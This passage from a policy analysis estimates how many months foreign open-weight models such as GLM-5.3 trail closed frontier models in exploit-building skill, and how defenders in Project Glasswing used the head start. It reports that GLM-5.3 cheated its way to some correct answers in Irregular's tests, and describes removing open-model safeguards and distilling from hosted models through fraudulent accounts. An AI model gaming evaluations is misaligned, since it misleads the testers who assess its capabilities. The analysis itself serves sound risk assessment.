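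The evidence for GLM-5.3 is better. Baptista and Chen of Reuters report Z.ai's own scores on two benchmarks. *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (Blanco, 2026) reports the counts from Anthropic's exploit-building tests. The table lists these results alongside Epoch's October estimate.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding flaws), reported by Z.ai | 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% |
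| ExploitBench (exploiting flaws), reported by Z.ai | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| Anthropic's exploit-building tests | 50 successes in 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 successes |
| Epoch's cyber index | Highest open model | Best closed models of 6–7 months earlier |

Anthropic's tests are the most direct evidence, because only they compare GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview itself. A difference of six successes in about 400 attempts could easily be chance. Anthropic sells closed models and gains if governments see open ones as dangerous, so its results call for some caution. But a company has little to gain from announcing that a free Chinese model has caught up with one of its best.

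GLM-5.3 could trail Mythos 5 by 24 points on ExploitBench and still match Mythos Preview, which is an earlier model. Z.ai's score for its own model is probably about right. KrASIA, a business news site, reports that Z.ai's ExploitBench score rose from 24.4% with GLM-5.2 to 54.4% with GLM-5.3, and the British and American institutes also measured 24% for GLM-5.2. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as the previous model at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

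Epoch's index is harder to reconcile with GLM-5.3 matching Mythos Preview. Six to seven months before 28 August is late January to late February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. On this measure, GLM-5.3 had caught up with the closed models of the winter but was still behind Mythos Preview.

A match in 143 days is also surprising because Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend when Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of them about building exploits. A developer who stayed four to seven months behind the trend would need 11 to 14 months to reach that level. Z.ai may have moved that much faster, since it trained GLM-5.3 specifically on cyber tasks, but one company's tests are weak evidence that it did.

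Mythos Preview also changed between April, when Anthropic announced it, and May, when a better version completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts. Measuring how long an open model took to match the May version means using a harder target and a start date five weeks later.

These results suggest that GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits, but they do not show that the two are interchangeable, so 143 days is best treated as a minimum lag for a full equivalent. An attacker may not need a full equivalent. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 had produced working one-click attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, for roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users. If that is the capability a government is worried about, the relevant lag ended by 28 August, regardless of how GLM-5.3 compares with Mythos Preview.

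### Levels that no open model has reached

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. No open-weight model had matched it by early December, so the full lag could not yet be measured. Even the earlier GPT-6 Astra can be far ahead of open models. In the comparison that Amazon published with its open model Ergo, GPT-6 Astra scored more than three times as high as Ergo on a test of scientific work.

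An official who needs a forecast can only apply past lags. A lag of four to seven months from November 2026 would put the first open equivalent between March and June 2027. The lag of eight to ten months measured on private benchmarks would put it between July and September.

Such forecasts are likely to be too early for the hardest capabilities. Researchers can calculate a lag only after an open model has caught up, so their averages leave out levels that open developers have not yet reached. A skill that takes those developers two years to match will not appear in the data until the two years are over. AISI gave a similar warning about its own result, which came from models that had caught up with the closed frontier of February. AISI said it could not predict whether open models would repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

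### Biology

The hacking figures cannot be used to estimate the lag in biology. AISI says its tests support no inference about other capabilities, and the lag varies by skill. In September 2026, Epoch AI found open models about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-assembled furniture. Its general index had shown a lag of four months in May.

There is too little evidence on biology to estimate the lag in months. The closest thing to a measurement is the laboratory-troubleshooting test that OpenAI ran before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. Open and closed models scored nearly the same, which could mean that there is almost no lag or that the test was too easy to show one.

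The biological part of CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 covers the model's safeguards, which blocked fewer sensitive questions than those of the American models used for comparison. That makes it easier to get an answer, but it does not show whether the answer would help anyone make a weapon. A government considering a restriction on biological grounds would have to commission the missing test of biological capability. The test would use the same hard questions for current open models and closed models from the past year or two, all with safeguards removed, to find which closed model each open one matched.

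### Errors in the estimates

Measurements overstate the lag when testers do too little elicitation on open models, meaning the work of finding the prompts, tools and settings that bring out a model's best performance. Developers do this thoroughly for their own models, and a determined attacker could spend months on it, but outside testers often run an open model with its default setup. AISI did no special tuning and thinks it slightly underestimated open models as a result.

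Safeguards have a similar effect. UK AISI / CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the most those models could do, but the public gets them with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the tests, and anyone with an open model's weights can remove its safeguards altogether. For a criminal with an ordinary account, an open model that is six months behind in measured capability may already be more useful than the American models.

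Training aimed at the tests, by contrast, can make the lag look smaller than it is. Axios reported that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks in controlled environments, and KrASIA reported that the model's large gain on ExploitBench came without any change to its base model. Much of that gain is evidently real, since the Firefox attacks worked. But it may be narrower than the score implies, and Z.ai concedes that the model is weaker at deeper exploitation.

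Private tests do not always show open models further behind, though. The open model GLM-5.1 beat Opus 4.6, which was only two months older, on one unpublished set of ten simulated break-ins built from flaws the testers had discovered themselves.

Cheating can also make the lag look shorter than it is. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result it had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). But the model reached some of its correct answers in Irregular's evaluation by cheating, as Pogorelec reported in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Testers may count such answers as skill unless they read the records of what the model did.

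Finally, closed models work before companies announce them. If Anthropic had a usable Mythos Preview in February, the capability existed for more than six months before GLM-5.3's weights appeared, although the gap between the public dates is less than five months. The earlier date is the right one for judging how fast open developers catch up, but most defenders could not prepare for a model they had not heard of, so their preparation time should be counted from the public date.

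### When the foreign lag differs from the open lag

Most of these estimates compare open models with closed ones, regardless of country. For a release restriction, only the lag of foreign open models matters. For the United States the distinction has made little difference so far, because the best open models have mostly been Chinese. Counting only Chinese open models hardly changes the results of the 17-benchmark analysis for the period since July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1. Before then, the Chinese lag was notably longer than the lag for open models in general.

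The lag of open models overall could again differ from the lag of Chinese open models. If an American developer published the best open model in the world, the overall lag behind closed models would shrink at once, but Chinese open models would be no closer than before. A restriction could cause a delay in this situation because no foreign open model would match the American one, but an official who used the overall lag would underestimate how much time the restriction could gain.

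Comparing the best American model with the best Chinese one can mislead in the opposite way, because Chinese companies also keep some models closed. In Epoch AI's data, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, then available only through a hosted service, scored 149.1 at the end of March 2026, while Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model from January, scored 148.2. That gap was small, but if Chinese developers kept more of their best models closed, China could catch up with the United States while its open models stayed months behind.

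A European government acting alone would also have to count American open models as foreign. Its lag would end when an equivalent model first appeared from either country, so it could be shorter than the American lag but never longer.

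## Judging whether the lag will last

Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by seven months on average, according to Epoch AI, but the gap has been as short as four months and as long as 14. An official who plans on seven months could therefore get about half as much time, or twice as much. These figures include models that Chinese companies keep closed, so the lag for open-weight models alone may vary even more.

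The lag varies this much because it changes in jumps. It grows by a day each day between open releases, and then a single release can cut it by months. GLM-5.3 came out about ten weeks after GLM-5.2, and KIberblick reports that the score on ExploitGym, a test of building exploits, rose from 29 to 105 when each model had two hours. Z.ai wrote that its model's hacking skill had grown faster than the company expected, so outside forecasters had little chance of predicting the jump. Closed models also improve in jumps, as Mythos Preview did in April, and a large enough advance can add months to the lag at once.

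Forecasts based on plausible causes can also be wrong. In April 2024, Withers suggested in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* that rising costs and growing secrecy might lengthen the lag. Nine months later DeepSeek published R1, and the lag shortened instead.

### Computing power and copying

Unequal computing power is the main factor lengthening the lag. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai), combined. According to Cheung and Wang's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (2026), DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had 5% of America's computing power and was therefore two years behind. The measured lags are much shorter than two years, so something must be making up for much of the shortfall in computing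 power.

Copying is part of the explanation. Once one company shows that a method works, others know it is worth pursuing and can often reconstruct it from public information. Epoch AI reports that a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several laboratories followed within months. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with a tenth of the computation that o1 needed.

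Copying has limits, though, because American companies can read Chinese papers too, and a company that knows exactly what to do may still need three months for the training run. But a developer that already has a strong base model can skip the longest part of the work. Z.ai used the same base for GLM-5.3 as for GLM-5.2, and all the improvement came from post-training, the later stage of refining a model on chosen examples and tasks. The lag in one narrow skill can therefore shrink much faster than the lag in general ability. For the same reason, base models already on the internet may be capable of more than their current scores show.

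Theft could shorten the lag further. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists industrial espionage among the ways Chinese developers try to make up for scarce chips. A government that stole a model's weights would probably use them quietly, which would not count as an open release, but if the thief leaked them, the lag would end that day.

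The gap in computing power may well widen. According to figures cited by Cheung and Wang, America's four biggest technology firms invested $350 billion or more in AI in 2025, while their Chinese equivalents invested less than $40 billion. Washington announced tighter chip restrictions again on 16 November 2026. The leading companies can also run more of the best models to speed up their own research. But Chinese developers can smuggle chips, rent them abroad or buy more from Huawei. Epoch AI thinks the capability gap between the two countries is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years but is less sure about later years.

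### The dispute over distillation

Distillation lets a developer benefit from a stronger model without having its weights. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model. The project appears in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents.

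An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. A commentary from Fudan University treats the American complaints as partly an effort to keep AI competition aligned with American interests.

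Anthropic says that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used fraudulent accounts to have over 16 million exchanges with Claude. CNAS cites an estimate that these exchanges came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens, compared with 6.4 billion in the set of worked examples used to fine-tune R1. It argues that such an investment would be a "remarkable strategic error" if the technique were not worthwhile. That is a good reason to think distillation helps, but it doesn't show how much. As CNAS acknowledges, measuring the effect would mean training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, and outsiders have neither the data nor the hundreds of millions of dollars required.

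Epoch AI's April analysis is the most useful attempt to estimate how far distillation can narrow a gap in computing power. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, distillation reduced computation several-fold on a test of science questions and by far more on a mathematics test. From this and other patchy evidence, Epoch AI guesses that distillation can shrink a tenfold gap by a factor of several but not close it. The reduction can be much greater for a developer that wants only one narrow skill.

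A simple calculation shows what this could mean in months. Suppose that a follower has 1/R of the leader's computing power when the leader reaches some level of ability. The computation needed for that level then falls by a factor of r each year, while the follower's computing power grows by a factor of k. The follower catches up after

ln R / ln(r × k) years

If the gap in computing power, R, is 10 and the growth rates r and k are both 3, the lag is 12.6 months. If distillation cuts the computation needed to a third, the effective gap falls to 3.3 and the lag to 6.6 months. The growth rates are invented and real progress is less smooth, but the example suggests that both sides of the dispute could be partly right, because distillation could nearly halve the lag while leaving most of the work to the follower's own engineers. Doubling the gap in computing power would add only about four months,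 which is one reason not to expect chip controls to lengthen the lag quickly.

People who train models tend to think distillation is becoming less important. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, writes that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point, and that the largest gains come from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and learns from checked results. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, agrees and adds that Anthropic's Fable 5 probably appeared too late to have been used to train Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2. That conflicts with White House science adviser Michael Kratsios's accusation that Moonshot used Fable's outputs to improve Kimi K3. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 was distilled from two other American models, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*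 (2026). Z.ai did not respond to Axios.

Hacking offers a partial test. Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks in July but much worse at building exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers the possible explanation that Anthropic's safeguards block advanced offensive requests, which leaves few such answers to copy. If so, stronger protection of hosted models lengthens the lag in dangerous skills. But a month later Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which had more than doubled its predecessor's exploit scores after training on cyber tasks. Z.ai may have used some distilled material in that training, so the gain may have depended partly on copying. Even so, it suggests that blocking answers will not hold back a determined developer for long.

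A release restriction leaves this route open because it keeps the weights off the internet but still lets people query the hosted model. Companies can guard against this by banning accounts, hiding a model's reasoning or limiting their best models to selected customers. CNAS describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. It also warns that once one Chinese developer's model has acquired a skill, other developers can distil it from that model. Better protection would therefore mainly delay the first foreign copy.

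### How the restriction changes the lag

Foreign developers can build directly on a model whose weights are published, and they can train their own models on its outputs without an account that someone could suspend. Withholding the weights removes both options, which should lengthen the lag. NTIA noted in its 2024 report that leading laboratories had already used the architecture and training process of Meta's Llama 2 to build models of similar ability.

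That evidence dates from a time when the most popular open base was American. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* cites figures showing that Alibaba's Qwen was the base for 1% of new adaptations of open models in January 2024 and 69% in February 2026. Chinese models now help American developers too. Thinking Machines, for example, used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in an early stage of training Inkling. A Chinese developer that lost access to new American weights could still build on several good Chinese models.

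Holdouts other than China depend more on models built elsewhere. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Of the 40 language-model projects that disclose their method, 19 build on an existing open model and four combine that with building from scratch. An American restriction might slow some of them, but they could switch to China's Qwen, so withholding American weights probably lengthens the lag very little now. It would matter more if an American open model were far ahead of every Chinese one.

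The restriction could also shorten the lag. If American developers earned less and released new models more slowly, foreign developers would have less catching up to do. This effect is probably weak, because the companies at the frontier earn their money mainly from hosted models, which the restriction does not cover. More likely, foreign developers would gain customers and spend the income on computing. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* notes that GLM-5.2 came out one day after the American government restricted access to Anthropic's newest models, and argues that such measures make open models more attractive. The timing alone does not show that customers switched.

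An American rule might also give Chinese companies a reason to publish sooner. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, said in an interview cited by Cheung and Wang that publishing a model brings fame and some paid business, and that Americans would not accept a closed Chinese service. If the best American open models were held back, a Chinese one would get more attention. Nobody has measured any of these effects, and they are probably small compared with the ordinary variation in the lag, from four to 14 months. It is reasonable to leave them out of the central forecast and widen the range a little.

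### Whether foreign developers will keep publishing

A foreign developer can have an equivalent model and still not release it. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights on 14 August. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reported that a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. Z.ai spent the two weeks before publication evaluating the model's safety with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

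KIberblick judges that outsiders cannot tell what the delay achieved. It also reports that the full model's licence, unlike the MIT licence on the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, requires very large hosting companies to pass a safety review by Z.ai before using the model commercially. That requirement applies only to a few giant firms, so an attacker with a rented server would not face it. The delay was also not much longer than an ordinary gap between launching a model and publishing its weights. Moonshot, for example, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and published its weights 11 days later, ahead of schedule. The episode shows that a Chinese company will consider a pause, but it does not justify forecasting a pause of several months.

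Commercial decisions may matter more, and they can change within a year. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba has held back some of its best Qwen models to sell access to them. Zhipu and Baidu moved toward open releases after the success of R1.

Beijing could also restrict open-weight releases. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argues that the government can stop a release whenever it wants, so the publication of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 implies that officials found the risk acceptable. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for openness but also for security and controllability. Webster reads this as a tension that Beijing has not resolved, and he thinks a cyber threat to China's own interests could lead Beijing to favor control.

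China shows several signs of moving towards control. Its commerce ministry has met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models. At a roundtable organised by the country's highest court in May, the law scholar Chen Bing proposed three tiers: simple registration for basic open models, security assessment for frontier ones, and in principle no open release for technology that bears on national security. By late July, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster was explaining similar ideas to the public.

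On 16 October, the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies and took comments until 15 November. The draft would prohibit the export of malicious-code generation and restrict technology for discovering vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Both are close to the skills that made GLM-5.3 worrying. But AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), another Reuters report, says that the ministry promised simplified licensing for open-source exports and excluded technology already in the public domain. GLM-5.3 is therefore probably exempt. Its successor is harder to classify, because a model's weights are not in the public domain until somebody uploads them. For the lag, the most important detail in the final text will be how it treats that first upload.

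China also has strong reasons to keep publishing. Cheung and Wang explain that outside developers improve the models for free and that Chinese chipmakers can tune their hardware to them, both of which help a country short of advanced chips. Open models win China influence in developing countries. An engineer at Zhipu told them that publication adds little danger for China, since few people can run the largest models at scale. A general ban therefore looks unlikely, but a limit on the few models best at hacking is plausible. Such a limit would lengthen the lag in hacking, the capability an American restriction is most likely to target.

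### Forecasting with a range

Forecasters should assign probabilities to several possible lags and say in advance what would change those probabilities. For example, a forecast for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, could use Epoch AI's shortest, average and longest lags for Chinese models. The probabilities here are invented.

| Lag | First foreign open equivalent | Probability |
|---|---|---|
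| 4 months | March 2027 | 40% |
| 7 months | June 2027 | 40% |
| 14 months | January 2028 | 20% |

The average of these is 7.2 months. If no equivalent has appeared by April 2027, five months after release, the four-month case is ruled out. The seven-month case is then twice as likely as the 14-month one, so the expected time remaining is two-thirds of two months plus one-third of nine, or 4.3 months. Subtracting five months from the original average would give only 2.2. Defenders should still prepare for March, because only an early release would hurt them.

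The forecast needs a fixed review date, perhaps every month, and some events should prompt a revision at once:

- **A foreign developer announces a stronger model.** Testers should try the hosted version immediately and assume that the weights will follow within two weeks unless the developer says otherwise.
- **A closed model makes a large jump.** The new level gets its own range and its own start date. The forecast for older levels stays as it was.
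- **China issues its final export catalogue, or blocks a release.** The longer lags become more likely for the capabilities affected, provided no other country has a developer close behind.
- **Someone steals or leaks a closed model's weights.** A leak brings the public date forward to that day, while a theft without publication raises the probability of the short lag.
- **The supply of chips changes.** This can wait for the next review, because new hardware takes months to affect a finished model.

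Public trackers can help with the monthly review, but they are slow to update. The website described in *How far do open weights trail the frontier* recalculates the gap as new scores arrive, but it still had no score for GLM-5.2 after that model's release. A government relying on such a site could miss the 11 to 14 days of warning that Moonshot and Z.ai gave this summer.

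## What software defenders can do in the time gained

Extra months help only if defenders use them to make software harder to attack. Fixing a single flaw takes five steps: someone finds it, someone confirms it is real, a developer writes a fix, the developer ships the fix in an update, and users install the update. Attackers can exploit the flaw until users install the update, so the slowest step largely determines how much protection the extra months provide.

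The best evidence comes from Project Glasswing, which has given selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview since April 2026. Its twelve launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and Anthropic.

### How long each step takes

AI models can now find software flaws quickly. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in 2025. According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, version 150 of the browser fixed 271 flaws that a later model, Mythos Preview, found in its first search.

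Confirming a flaw takes longer than finding one with a model, because a person has to reproduce the problem. When Anthropic searches open-source software, it relies on outside security firms to check the possible flaws its models report. Between May and November, these firms checked about 27 reports a day, while more than 31,000 others waited. At that pace, they would need over three years to clear the backlog.

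Large companies take months to write and ship a fix. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) uses records from the Zero Day Initiative, which reports the flaws researchers find to the companies responsible and publishes an advisory once a fix is out. Before they had Mythos Preview, the Glasswing firms took an average of about 109 days to fix a reported flaw (a geometric mean, which a few very slow cases distort less than an ordinary average). They fixed only 28% of flaws within 90 days, the period that researchers commonly allow before publishing details.

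Browser developers can ship finished fixes much sooner. Anthropic found a median gap of 19 days between a Firefox security fix and its release to users, and Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. Linux distributions such as Debian and Ubuntu, which package other people's software, typically ship a fix within a day of the flaw's publication. But some finished fixes never reach the versions people use. In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, Bressers (2026) interviews a researcher who searches for fixes that developers have made in a project's main code but left out of a released version.

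Installing fixes may be the slowest step, and it is the one with the least data. Businesses take many weeks or months to deal with a known flaw, according to Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*. Mozilla ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after shipping a fix, to protect people who update slowly, as its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains. Much of the software in connected devices has no security team to update it, and some cannot be updated at all, according to Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*. A few more months will not help the owners of those devices unless they replace or disconnect them.

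If a company needs 109 days to ship a fix and its customers need another month or two to install it, the process takes 139 to 169 days, even when someone finds the flaw on the first day. That is about as long as the 143 days between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3. Defenders already use the warning time that exists without a restriction, so a restriction can help even if it adds less time than that. If it gained 52 days, it would help with the flaws whose fixes were within 52 days of being installed when an open model would otherwise have appeared.

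### What Glasswing has found and fixed

By Anthropic's count, its partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the first month. Outsiders cannot see what the partners fix quietly in their own products, but they can follow the open-source flaws that Anthropic itself reports. The table compares the counts published in May (Anthropic, 2026) with those for November, which *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) checked against a critic's figures.

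| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The reported flaws include some that nobody has checked, because some maintainers accept unchecked reports. The November reports went to 680 projects, according to Anthropic (2026). The share of reported flaws with a patch had doubled since May, from 6% to 12%. But Anthropic was reporting about 21 flaws a day and the projects were patching about three, so the number of unpatched reported flaws rose from 1,499 to 4,458.

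Anthropic wrote in May that the bottleneck was the human capacity to triage and report flaws and to design and deploy patches. Some maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, had already asked the company to report flaws more slowly.

A harsher assessment from the security company VulnCheck, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counts only 217 fixes, 15 more than in September, against nearly 12,000 new findings. Cornelißen explains that 217 is the number of entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have published a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. The larger number better measures protection. VulnCheck also sells vulnerability data, which gives it a reason to be critical.

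VulnCheck reports that attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities it credits to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But successful defence would also produce a low number, since defenders aim to fix flaws before attackers find them.

Its complaint about the burden on maintainers is stronger. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner, confirmed six as low-severity, and have yet to assess the other nine. In an analysis that VulnCheck cites, Claude rated 91.5% of its findings critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Anthropic reports that 94.2% of findings are valid, but that figure covers only the sixth or so that outside firms have checked. It also counts duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix as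 valid.

### Why faster searching does not produce many more fixes

Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, set out the costs behind this bottleneck. In slightly simplified notation, their cost per accepted fix is

(G + V + R + T) / (N × p)

where G is the cost of generating candidate reports, V of checking them, R of preparing fixes, and T of the maintainers' own review and release work. N is the number of candidates and p is the share that turn out to be real.

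Suppose a model produces 1,000 candidate flaws at $20 each and half are real. Each candidate takes two hours to check, and each real flaw takes eight hours to fix, review and ship, all at $100 an hour. The total is $620,000 for 500 fixes, or $1,240 per fix. If the model were free, the cost per fix would fall only to $1,200. If instead each report came with good enough evidence to halve the checking time, it would fall to $1,040. These numbers are invented, but they show why a cheaper or faster search does little when people still have to do most of the checking and fixing.

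A government that wants to use the extra time well should spend much of its effort on checking and fixing software flaws. Anthropic initially committed up to $100 million in credits for using its model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. Partners can use the credits to draft and test fixes, but the credits do not pay volunteers to review those fixes.

Sending maintainers fewer, better reports can help. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects. Cornelißen runs a smaller scheme that checks every finding before reporting it. Maintainers have fixed the problems in 80% of its 120 reports to 15 projects, compared with 12% of Anthropic's. He has an obvious interest in that comparison,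 and his scheme may have picked easier projects, but the difference is large.

Anthropic has moved partly in the other direction by launching a service in October that sends unreviewed reports to open-source projects that ask for them. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) attributes this to Anthropic's limited human capacity to validate findings. The service removes a delay for projects with spare staff, but for others it would move the checking from Anthropic's contractors to the maintainers.

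### Comparing firms with and without access

Mosk estimates how many flaws firms in the programme would have disclosed without Mythos Preview, which cannot be worked out from the programme's own counts. Mosk compares the 12 launch partners and IBM, which joined in May, with 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic's terms excluded throughout. The Chinese firms include Huawei, Lenovo and several makers of home routers. The data cover October 2025 to September 2026, six months on either side of the launch.

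The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change among firms without access from the change among firms with it. For firm i in month t, the equation is

log(1 + N) = α_i + δ_t + β × (access) + error

where N is the number of vulnerabilities published in the firm's products, α_i is the firm's usual level, and δ_t captures anything that affected all firms in that month. "Access" is 1 for a Glasswing firm once it has the model and 0 otherwise. The estimate of β is 0.784, and e^0.784 is about 2.2, so disclosures more than doubled relative to the Chinese firms. That comes to about 36 extra disclosures per firm per month, on top of a previous average of 29.

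The extra flaws included serious ones. High-impact vulnerabilities rose about two and a half times, and those that an attacker could exploit remotely without a password roughly doubled. The firms were also publishing new discoveries, not just old ones. The median time between reserving an identification number for a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22, whereas flaws from a backlog would have waited a long time.

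To test the result, Mosk pretended that the launch had happened a year earlier and found no effect. Leaving out any single Glasswing firm changed the estimate only slightly. He also found no sign that China had tightened its disclosure rules after April, which would have made the American firms look better by comparison. Epoch AI (2026) counted around 1,550 high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities from notable organisations in June, more than three times the monthly record before the Mythos Preview announcement.

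The estimated effect is smaller in a comparison with 26 large non-Chinese firms, including Oracle, Intel and Adobe. Disclosures rose by about 40% relative to these firms, and the statistical evidence is weaker. This comparison covers only the first two months, ending in May, because some of the 26 firms may have gained access in June. The rise relative to the Chinese firms was also modest in those two months, at roughly 27% and then 68%, so the short period may explain much of the difference.

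Other AI tools may also have caused part of the rise. The firms' own teams went from about four credited finds per firm per month to 32, which is good evidence that access mattered. But those finds account for only about a third of the total increase. Outsiders' reports to the same firms tripled, mostly from people with no credited finds in 2024. Some of them may have worked for other firms with access, but others may have used AI models that anyone could buy, perhaps concentrating on well-known American products.

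Mosk also finds that vendors did not take longer to fix flaws as the number of disclosures grew. For flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, his estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. This is encouraging for large companies, but it is weak evidence about volunteer projects, and it covers only flaws that firms had fixed and disclosed. The 13 firms' extra disclosures come to about 470 a month. If all of these came from the 10,000 serious flaws that Glasswing partners found in the first month, the firms would need about 21 months to disclose all 10,000. Large firms may therefore have a long queue of undisclosed flaws too.

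### Whether attacks fell

After the launch, the share of the Glasswing firms' vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms' share. That is about two thirds of the Glasswing firms' 1.4% share before the launch. Most of the fall was in zero-days, flaws that attackers were already using when the public learned of them.

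However, the number of exploited vulnerabilities did not change. Before the launch, the Glasswing firms disclosed about 340 flaws a month, and attackers exploited around 6.5 of them within three months, or 1.9%. If the firms disclosed 680 flaws and attackers still exploited 6.5, the share would halve with no drop in successful attacks. Mosk attributes the fall to this dilution and describes it as "suggestive rather than established". Exploited flaws are so rare that his data can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise or fall.

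The extra fixes may have been useful even though the number did not change. Attackers without a comparable model were unlikely to find those flaws between April and August. The fixes matter more once attackers have such a model, as they did after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August. Mosk's data end on 28 October, and most of the vulnerabilities he could follow for three months were published before those weights. A better test would compare how many flaws attackers exploited from September onwards in the products of firms that had used Mythos Preview and in those of similar firms that had not.

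The study has other limits. Anthropic chose the firms, which include some of the largest and best-staffed software companies in the world, so smaller firms might gain less from the same access. Public records show what firms disclose, but not how many flaws remain or whether anyone installed the fixes, so the study measures the work of software makers but not the safety of their customers.

### What the case shows about a national rule

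Glasswing was Anthropic's decision about its own closed model, and it needed no government rule. Anthropic had a model worth using, chose the partners, paid for much of the computing and arranged for outside firms to check findings. A release restriction provides none of these things, and an American developer barred from publishing weights may keep the model for its paying customers. To get a similar result, the government would have to make early access for defenders part of the rule, perhaps as a condition of the licence, and fund the people who check and fix the flaws.

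Mosk's comparison also leaves out what would have happened if the weights had been public. He compares firms that had Mythos Preview with firms that did not, at a time when attackers did not have it either. If Anthropic had published the weights in April, Huawei, small software companies and independent researchers could have used the model to search their own code, while attackers used it to look for ways in. Nobody has data on how that would have turned out. The study therefore supports giving defenders early access, but it does not measure the benefit of withholding the model from everyone else.

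Once a programme like Glasswing exists, the value of extra time can be roughly estimated. At 470 extra disclosures a month, 52 more days would let the 13 firms disclose about 800 more vulnerabilities, nearly always with a fix, before an equivalent open-weight model came out. At the rate since May, open-source projects would patch about 170 more of the flaws that Anthropic reported. Both totals would be lower if the easiest fixes came first, and the protection would be lower still where users had not installed the updates. Both estimates assume that the restriction gains 52 days.

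### Attacks based on published fixes

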